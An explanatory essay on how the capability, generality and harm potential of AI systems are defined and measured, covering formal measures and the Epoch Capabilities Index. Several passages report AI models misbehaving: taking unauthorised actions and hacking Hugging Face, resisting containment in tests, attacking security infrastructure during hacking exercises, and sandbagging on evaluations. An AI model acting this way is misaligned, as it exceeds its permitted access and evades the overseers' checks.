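# Measuring and labelling the capability, generality and harm potential of AI systems

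## What people mean when they call an AI system powerful

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that perform tasks which usually require human intelligence, such as writing text, proving theorems or recognising faces. Companies, journalists, researchers and lawmakers often sum up a whole system in one word, such as "powerful", "frontier" or "high-risk", or in one number, such as its score on an index. Such a label can refer to how difficult the tasks the system can do are, how many kinds of task it can do, or how much harm it could cause. In the newest language models all three have tended to rise together, which is probably why people use one word for them. But a system can rate high on one and low on another. A chess program can play better than any human and do nothing else, while a program that sorts job applications can treat thousands of people unfairly without being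 good at anything difficult. Laws and companies' release decisions now depend on these labels, so it matters what each one measures.

### Two uses from 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its coming model, Astra, needed stronger protections than its earlier models. The headline of AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) does not specify what Astra is capable of. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes a claim about cybersecurity specifically. It says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. It also says that harm could come from malicious people using the model, or from the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious person involved. It does not say whether Astra is equally far ahead in other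 fields, such as law or medicine.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and Axios quoted OpenAI in the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no universal definition, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, but people typically use the term for an AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Within three days, the public description of Astra had broadened from a claim about hacking to something close to a claim about cognitive tasks in general.

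In November, "powerful" covered even more. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many staff at the two companies thought unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. The sources described both greater ability, with rapid advances in reasoning across mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and problems with control, since the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. As public signs of the models' power, Mills listed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The proof is evidence of extreme ability and hurt nobody, while the hack is evidence of both ability and what the models will do without authorisation.

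Axios ran the story under two titles, one with "too powerful" and one with "too unsafe", as though the words were interchangeable. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company regards its responsibility as starting in training, and developers use their own models, so "too powerful to release" is a statement only about outside users.

### Amodei's definition of "powerful AI"

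Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to pin the phrase down. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats a definition from an earlier essay in order to be precise about what level of AI raises concerns for civilisation. "Powerful AI" in this sense is a model with all of these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, so that it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
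- It has every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it autonomously, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
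- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can act independently on unrelated tasks or work together as human colleagues would.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The property about Nobel Prize winners combines a level of difficulty with a breadth of fields. The interfaces and laboratory equipment depend largely on what people connect to the model. The number of copies depends on how many chips the owner has, so a company with the same model and a hundredth of the chips would, on a strict reading, not have powerful AI. The list doesn't cover what the AI tends to do, who may use it or what safeguards surround it. That seems reasonable, because Amodei is defining a level of AI and leaves the dangers to be argued for separately, so the definition doesn't rule out a harmless system.

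The word "powerful" is hard to apply to systems that fit only part of the list. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician presented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude. That result shows the system can prove unsolved theorems, but not whether it can write novels, and it gives very little evidence about whether it can run a laboratory for a week. Anyone with the definition can check a system against each item and report which properties it has, which is impossible for someone who hears only the word "powerful".

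### Capability, generality and the other terms

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it properly, measured by the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. A chess engine has very high capability at chess because it can beat opponents that almost nobody else can.

*Generality* is how evenly a system's success extends across different kinds of task, up to a given difficulty. The chess engine has almost none, because it can only play chess. A language model that can summarise a contract, translate a poem and repair a program has a good deal. Counting the topics a system will attempt can overstate its generality, because it may do much better on some than on others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but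 only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. The report calls performance "jagged" when a system excels at some hard tasks but fails at some basic ones.

How general a system looks also depends on how finely one divides up tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt it to a variety of tasks within biology. Someone who treats those as a single task would call it narrow. The European Union's AI Act has a legal category, the *general-purpose AI model*, for models that show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of tasks. AGI is a much stronger idea than either of these.

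*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. It is partly a design choice, because a developer can set up a coding assistant to ask permission before every command or let the same assistant work unattended overnight.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define alignment as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

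*Harm potential* is the harm a system could cause or enable, given its capability, propensities, safeguards, access and users. The same model, with the same capability, can have different harm potential depending on how it is released. If the developer of a model that can write malicious software keeps it on its own servers, filters requests and vets customers, a criminal will have some trouble getting help from it. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Part of harm potential is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. A model that only repeats what any search engine would find gives little uplift, even if its answers are alarming.

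*Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, in a stated setting. A chatbot that occasionally gets a drug dose wrong poses a small risk in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription, but a larger one to a person alone at home who trusts it.

*Reach* is how many people or organisations use a model or feel its effects. Early ChatGPT contrasts with the chess engine because it was weak by today's standards but had enormous reach. It gained 100 million users within two months, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that, at its launch, general-purpose systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams, write working software from simple prompts or answer PhD-level science questions. Reach multiplies the harm from rare faults. If one conversation in a million ends in seriously harmful advice, and 100 million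 people each have one conversation a day, about 100 conversations a day will end in such advice.

Narrow AI systems, which are built for one task or a few similar ones, can also pose significant risks. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the examples of biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations.

### Models and systems

When people call an AI powerful, they also often blur the difference between a model and a system. A *model* is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as instructions, tools, a chat window and safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications.

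These additions change what users can get done. Developers write extra software, known as scaffolding, that lets a model plan, keep notes, browse the web and run programs, and the resulting *AI agent* can finish jobs that the bare model could not. Filters block requests that the model could otherwise have met. Many recent models also answer hard mathematics and science questions better when the operator allows more computation per question, so their effective capability can rise after training has ended.

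A claim about a named model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the configuration. OpenAI stated that its published cybersecurity results for Astra reflected a special access programme for defensive work, not the default product. An ordinary subscriber using the app has the same model inside a different system, and should expect less help with hacking.

### Inferring capability from behaviour

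The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, said that the field had no widely accepted definition of "capability", partly because nobody observes a capability directly. Researchers observe a system's behaviour, meaning its outputs and the context in which it produces them, such as the prompt. They form an impression of what the system is capable of by watching its behaviour in many contexts.

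People can underestimate what a model can do. Users have often found ways to get better results after a model's release, such as telling it to "think step by step", and anyone who judged the model before they did would have underestimated it. People may also overestimate a model if its training data included the test questions and it is repeating memorised answers, or if it solves a mathematics problem in its usual form but fails when someone adds an irrelevant fact, a weakness that Bengio, Clare and colleagues report.

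A success is stronger evidence about a system's abilities than a failure. If a system completes a task fairly, it can do that task, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with another prompt, a better tool or more computing time. A developer therefore needs only a few good results to show that a model is clever, but has to worry about every untried approach when trying to show that it cannot help someone build a weapon. For this reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task. A system may also perform below its real ability on an evaluation, possibly to avoid scrutiny or restrictions, which is called *sandbagging*. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

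In the latest edition, from February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues do define capabilities, as the tasks or functions that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The last phrase sensibly accounts for the dependence on prompts and tools. The rest of the definition covers both which tasks a system can do and how well it does them, so it combines capability and generality in the senses given above. They add that the field still has no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, and that policymakers must work from a patchwork of tests and sources.

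### Scalar labels and profiles

A *scalar label* is a single word, grade or number applied to a whole system, such as "powerful" or an index score. "Frontier" is also a scalar label, but a relative one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use it for particularly capable general-purpose AI, and note that it sometimes means AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI of the day. A model can therefore lose the label without changing, because a rival has released a better one.

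A *profile* gives a system a separate score on each dimension, without combining the scores into a total. The scores can be words rather than numbers, as in these rough profiles of three systems of the kinds already described.

| | Chess engine | ChatGPT at its launch | Program that screens job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Beyond the best human players | Unreliable on professional exams and working code | Modest |
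| Generality | One game | Many kinds of text task | One task |
| Autonomy | Chooses its own moves | Replies to one message at a time | High, if the employer lets it reject people unreviewed |
| Reach | Chess players | 100 million users in two months | Everyone who applies |
| A plausible harm | Cheating in a tournament | False statements that users believe | Unfair rejections |

The most powerful of these systems is the chess engine if judged by difficulty and ChatGPT if judged by breadth or reach, while an applicant who has just lost a job to a faulty filter might reasonably name the third. To sum up each column in one word, somebody has to decide how much each row counts. That decision may be easier for capability alone. If scores on many different tests rise and fall together, statisticians can extract a *general factor*, a quantity that accounts for much of the shared variation, and one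 number might then stand in for many. But that number would not cover reach or safeguards, because they are not test scores.

Still, people often need something simpler than a profile to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model or whether a legal duty applies. These decisions usually rely on a *threshold*, a value above which a label, duty or safeguard applies. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is also a scalar label, and it is fairly informative because the company has stated which ability it concerns and what a model must be able to do to cross it.

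## Theory: formal definitions of capability and generality

Several researchers have tried to define capability and generality mathematically. Their formulas differ mainly in whether they give a whole system a single score or separately measure the difficulty of the tasks it can do and how evenly it succeeds. None of the formulas includes a term for harm, so a system's score doesn't reflect its safeguards or its users.

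### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

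They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
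- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

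The sum combines breadth and depth into a single score, so a specialist and a generalist can score the same. Suppose two environments each have a complexity of 3 bits, and therefore a weight of 1/8. An agent that collects all the reward in one and none in the other adds 1/8 to its score, as does an agent that collects half the reward in each.

Specialized systems score poorly on $\Upsilon$, which covers an infinite set of environments. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment, so it has very little weight. This is reasonable for a measure of general intelligence, but it makes $\Upsilon$ a poor guide to the hardest thing a system can do.

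The weights also depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing. The weights fall very fast as complexity rises. An environment that needs 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text, has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the others almost completely determines the score.

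No program can calculate $K$ exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test anyway, and noted that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different choice could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines.

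Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the score depends on the choice of weights. AIXI is a theoretical agent that has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction. With perverse enough weights, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of their constructions puts heavy weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from one favoured policy. Nobody would choose such weights in practice, but researchers have not found a uniquely natural choice, and Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

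### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to inferring intelligence from skill, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays excellent chess must have learned it, and so probably could have learned many other things, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the intelligence of its programmers.

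Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks. With a few subscripts left out, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

- $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on solving it.
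- $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is its probability.
- $GD$, the generalization difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the simplest program that does perfectly in training would need a lot of changes to cope with new situations, even with help from whatever the system started with.
- $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system before training.
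- $E$ stands for experience, the amount of relevant new information that the system receives during training.

Suppose two systems both reliably reach the required skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.2 units of experience, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5, while the second needs 0.6 units, which gives 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.75. By this measure, the first system is twice as intelligent as the second because it needs less experience to reach the same skill.

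Chollet's measure is therefore a poor substitute for capability. He would presumably agree, since he insists that high skill is not high intelligence. A model that has memorised how to exploit a security flaw is as dangerous as one that worked it out, but it would score low on his measure. Learning efficiency is more useful for predicting how a system will handle untested tasks. Even there, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) warns that a system with sufficiently broad training can look as though it is learning a new task when it isn't.

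Chollet acknowledges the value judgement in the formula, and says that the task values set its "subjective frame of reference". He disagrees with Legg and Hutter that one absolute scale could cover all intelligence, and recommends measuring against tasks that matter to humans. He concludes that human cognition is itself specialised, and general only in a limited sense. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when the goal is the longest route.

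*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls that a contradiction in terms. This seems unfair, because Chollet ties generality to a scope from the start, and a system can be general within one scope and narrow within a larger one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about the phrase "human-level", arguing that people differ enormously and that their competence depends on the kinds of task they have adapted to.

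However, Chollet's formula still averages over tasks. A system that learns a few tasks very efficiently can get the same score as one that learns many tasks fairly efficiently, so the score doesn't separate depth from breadth.

### Capability and generality from one curve

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains why the variance of a system's scores across tasks is a poor measure of its generality. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has a higher variance than one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, but only because its scores are twice as large. If every task is pass or fail, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of tasks passed, so it adds no information beyond the average. A program that fails every task has zero variance, so it would count as perfectly general.

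Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, solve part of this problem by arranging tasks in order of difficulty. In their view, a fully general agent is one that can do all the tasks up to some level of difficulty. They write $\psi_j(h)$ for the average performance of agent $j$ on tasks of difficulty $h$, from 0 to 1, and plot it as a curve. Capability is the area under the curve:

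$$\Psi_j = \int_0^\infty \psi_j(h) \, dh$$

For generality they first calculate a quantity that grows when the agent's successes lie at higher difficulties, and use it to get the *spread* of the curve. Generality is the reciprocal of spread:

$$M_j = \int_0^\infty h \, \psi_j(h) \, dh, \qquad S_j = \sqrt{2M_j - \Psi_j^2}, \qquad \Gamma_j = \frac{1}{S_j}$$

Spread is zero if the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, because its successes are then as close to the easy end as possible.

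Suppose three hypothetical agents attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. A steady agent solves everything up to 5 and nothing above. A patchy agent solves half the tasks at every level. An inverted agent fails everything up to 5 and solves everything above.

| | Capability $\Psi$ | $M$ | Spread $S$ | Generality $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Patchy agent | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
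| Inverted agent | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

All three have the same capability, and if the tasks are evenly spread over the scale, they also have the same average score. But a user can trust the steady agent with any task of difficulty below 5, whereas the patchy agent is as likely to fail at a trivial task as at a very hard one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem with generative AI, which can be very good on average but still hard to use productively because people can't tell where it will fail.

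Capability and generality can also vary separately in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave maze puzzles to 496 people and found a correlation of only 0.03 between the two measures (after rescaling generality to run from −1 to 1). On a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of that type but failed on simple series with another pattern. In an object recognition test the correlation was 0.92, though the researchers suspect that the narrow range of difficulties may have produced it.

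This definition of generality has limits. A program that solves nothing also has a spread of zero, so $\Gamma$ means little without $\Psi$. The curve also doesn't record which kinds of task the agent failed. The patchy agent might solve all the algebra problems and none of the geometry, or it might be erratic at both. Finally, the result covers only the tasks tested. A chess engine tested only on chess positions could come out as extremely general, so the tests themselves have to cover a range of subjects.

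### Choosing a scale of difficulty

The weakness of this approach is that its results depend on how one defines difficulty. Suppose a tester reorders the tasks so that those the patchy agent solves count as easy, from 0 to 5, and those it fails count as hard. The patchy agent now has a spread of zero. If the steady agent's successes are evenly distributed over the new order, it solves half the tasks at every level, and its generality drops to 0.2. The patchy agent now ranks as more general than the steady one, although both agents' answers are the same as before.

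That example is contrived, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a real one when they compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. In one analysis, a flower was difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. The most general program was a type of decision tree, and the most capable was a neural network. In another analysis, difficulty was the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The most general program was then a support vector machine, and the most capable was a linear discriminant, which are two other kinds of classifier.

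The paper replies that testers should derive difficulty from the task itself where possible, for example from the number of items to remember, the distortion of an image or the resources needed for a solution. If difficulty instead depends on how many other agents fail, anyone can shift the scale by adding many copies of one strange program. The paper also recommends including tasks that range from trivial to practically impossible. For the letter series, it used a purely computational measure, based on the length and running time of programs, which was a good guide to which series people found hard. The paper suggests that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, and that imperfect measures are useful in the meantime.

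This is a good reply for letter series and mazes, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose language model, because it's unclear how to put translating a poem and repairing a program on the same scale. Deriving difficulty from the task doesn't resolve this either, since both measures in the iris study did that and still gave conflicting results.

### When one profile beats another

A profile avoids the problem of merging scores, but only until someone wants to rank the systems. Suppose system A scores 90 on coding and 40 on translation, while system B scores 60 on coding and 65 on translation. If coding has weight $w$ and translation has the rest, A leads when

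$$90w + 40(1-w) > 60w + 65(1-w)$$

which works out as $w > 25/55$, or about 45%. With equal weights A wins by 65 to 62.5. With a weight of 40% on coding, B wins by 63 to 60.

Further testing of A and B cannot determine what $w$ should be. A software company and a publisher could reasonably choose different values, and a regulator who worries about hacking might give translation no weight. The calculation also assumes that, before weighting, a point in coding is worth the same as a point in translation, which is rarely obvious.

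One system can safely be ranked above another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A system that scored 92 and 70 would be ahead of both A and B however one weighted the two skills. The scales don't need to be comparable, because it's enough to know which system did better at each skill. But such clear wins get harder to find as one adds dimensions. Leike and Hutter proved that if one counts every computable environment, no policy is ever beaten in this way, because each policy does better than any given rival in some environment or at least ties with it in all of them.

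High generality makes agents easier to rank. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if two agents have maximum generality on the same scale of difficulty, the more capable one solves everything that the other solves. One number would then be enough to rank them. Researchers have used factor analysis, among other methods, to study how close real AI systems come to this.

### Generality in place of intelligence

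Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They argue that tests of intelligence rest on three assumptions:

- Generality: a system should do well on many tasks.
- Stability: there is a fixed set of tasks that indicates intelligence.
- Realism: intelligence is a real property that explains success on those tasks.

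They think only generality is necessary. In their thought experiment, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who cares about generality can train and test a robot on all three sports without believing in a fixed list of important sports or an underlying "athletic intelligence". If overlapping demands between tasks can explain why a model does well on many of them, the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence.

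They also have some evidence that intelligence tests are not very useful in practice. Models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, don't necessarily score higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This counts against using puzzle scores to choose a chatbot, but it's weaker evidence about ability, because people can prefer an answer for reasons other than its quality.

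The proposal runs into trouble when Dhar and colleagues say how to measure generality. They first define it as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is an average. They then argue, correctly, that an average is not enough, since one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. To fix this they turn to the curve of success against difficulty, but their formula for spread is not the one from 2021:

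$$S_j = \sqrt{\int_0^\infty \psi_j(h) \, (h - \bar{h}_j)^2 \, dh}$$

Here $\bar{h}_j$ is the average difficulty of the tasks that model $j$ solves. The formula measures how tightly successes cluster around that average, wherever it lies. The steady agent and the inverted agent therefore both get a generality of 0.31, although one solves all the easy tasks and the other solves none of them. An agent that solves every task from 0 to 10 gets only 0.11, which is less than the patchy agent's 0.15. These results are clearly unintended. The paper's case against intelligence doesn't depend on this formula, though, and someone who accepts that case could use the original formula.

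### Counting tasks

A more basic objection is that it's unclear what counts as one task. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model looks very general-purpose if its use is social media, but so do basic encryption algorithms, which have even more uses of that kind. It looks narrow if its only use is predicting the next token.

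Other ways of counting also give odd results. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a leaked document showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately treated a system as general if it brought in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. By that standard, they write, BlackRock's trading algorithm Aladdin should probably count as much more general than a language model. They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, for instance through the functions in its programming interface, but admit this is not fully rigorous. A chatbot with one text box could be counted as offering one function or thousands. Graded scales have the same problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one with five levels of generality, and its upper levels depend on how many domains of human cognitive work an agent has mastered, so somebody has to decide where one domain ends and the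 next begins.

Dividing tasks differently has the same effect as changing their weights. With equal weights on coding and translation, system A beat system B by 65 to 62.5. If the tester splits translation into French and Japanese, and each system gets its old translation score on both, B wins the equally weighted average of the three tasks by 63.3 to 56.7. Coding's weight has fallen from half to a third, below the 45% that A needs to win.

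So Dhar and colleagues still make a value judgement after replacing intelligence with generality. They make it when they choose the distribution of tasks, much as Legg and Hutter do when they choose a reference machine and Chollet does when he assigns values to tasks. This is less damaging than it might sound, because other people can inspect and change a list of tasks. The choice of how to divide up the tasks hardly matters if A stays ahead of B under every sensible division. If the order changes, as it does here, a tester can report that instead of naming a winner.

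## Statistical studies: whether one number can summarise benchmark scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If the same models score higher on every benchmark, the weighting of the scores hardly matters, and a single number can summarise them without losing much. Most studies have found that language models' scores are positively correlated across benchmarks, often strongly, but the studies disagree about how much a single number leaves out. Even a perfect correlation would not show that any one model is equally good at everything, because correlation only describes how models differ from one another.

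### Components and factors

Suppose five hypothetical models take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| E | 40 | 30 | 10 |

An analyst usually starts by standardising the scores. This means subtracting each test's average (60, 50 and 20 here) and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with a wide spread of scores doesn't dominate. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which can range from −1 to 1. In this table all three correlations are 0.7.

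*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first component. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the weights are equal and the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

With three tests and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 2.4/3, or 80%. Two smaller components account for the rest.

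*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about where scores come from. It treats each standardised score $z$ as a hidden factor $F$ that all the tests share, multiplied by a *loading* $\lambda$, plus a part $e$ that belongs to that test alone:

$$z = \lambda F + e$$

One factor reproduces the correlations in the table if $\lambda^2 = 0.7$, so each loading is about 0.84. The factor then accounts for 70% of the total variance. The first component's 80% is higher because it also includes some of the variance specific to individual tests. Researchers often report a third figure, the factor's share of the *common* variance, which excludes variance specific to one test. With a single factor, this share is always 100%. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare without checking which variance each refers to.

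### The first studies of language models

The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a general factor to explain this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, reviews early attempts to find a general factor in language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Their general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with model size, measured in parameters. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components to predict how models would perform on other tasks, including tasks for agents.

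These factors are harder to interpret than Spearman's because they are linked to model size. Developers found that larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a factor that looks like general ability may largely measure size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspects that the factors in both the 2023 study and Ilić and Gignac's study have this problem.

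### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A table like the one above is rarely complete for real models. Testers stop using old benchmarks when most models get nearly full marks, and early models score zero on the newest ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with these gaps by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. If an old model and a middling model have both taken one benchmark, and the middling model and a new one have both taken another, the old and new models can be compared through the middling one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as does an EU capability score.

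The equation is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$. This is the number that the index reports.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
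- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted score between 0% and 100%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a shallow slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes only about 13 points. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

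The equation doesn't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, so a score of 160 means that a model is ahead of GPT-5 by half the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

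The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch uses each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as how long the model may reason. This is suitable for estimating capability, but a model's index score may combine results from several configurations, some of them very slow or expensive.

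The index also bases difficulty on how other models perform. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned against this, because the scale can then shift with the choice of systems compared. Some researchers avoid the problem by rating the demands of each task directly. Epoch's scores do move a little when it adds data. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1, whose score was by then 166.

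*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous high, set by GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined Fable 5.2 at the top. Epoch AI illustrates what five points mean by comparing the index with the *time horizon* calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

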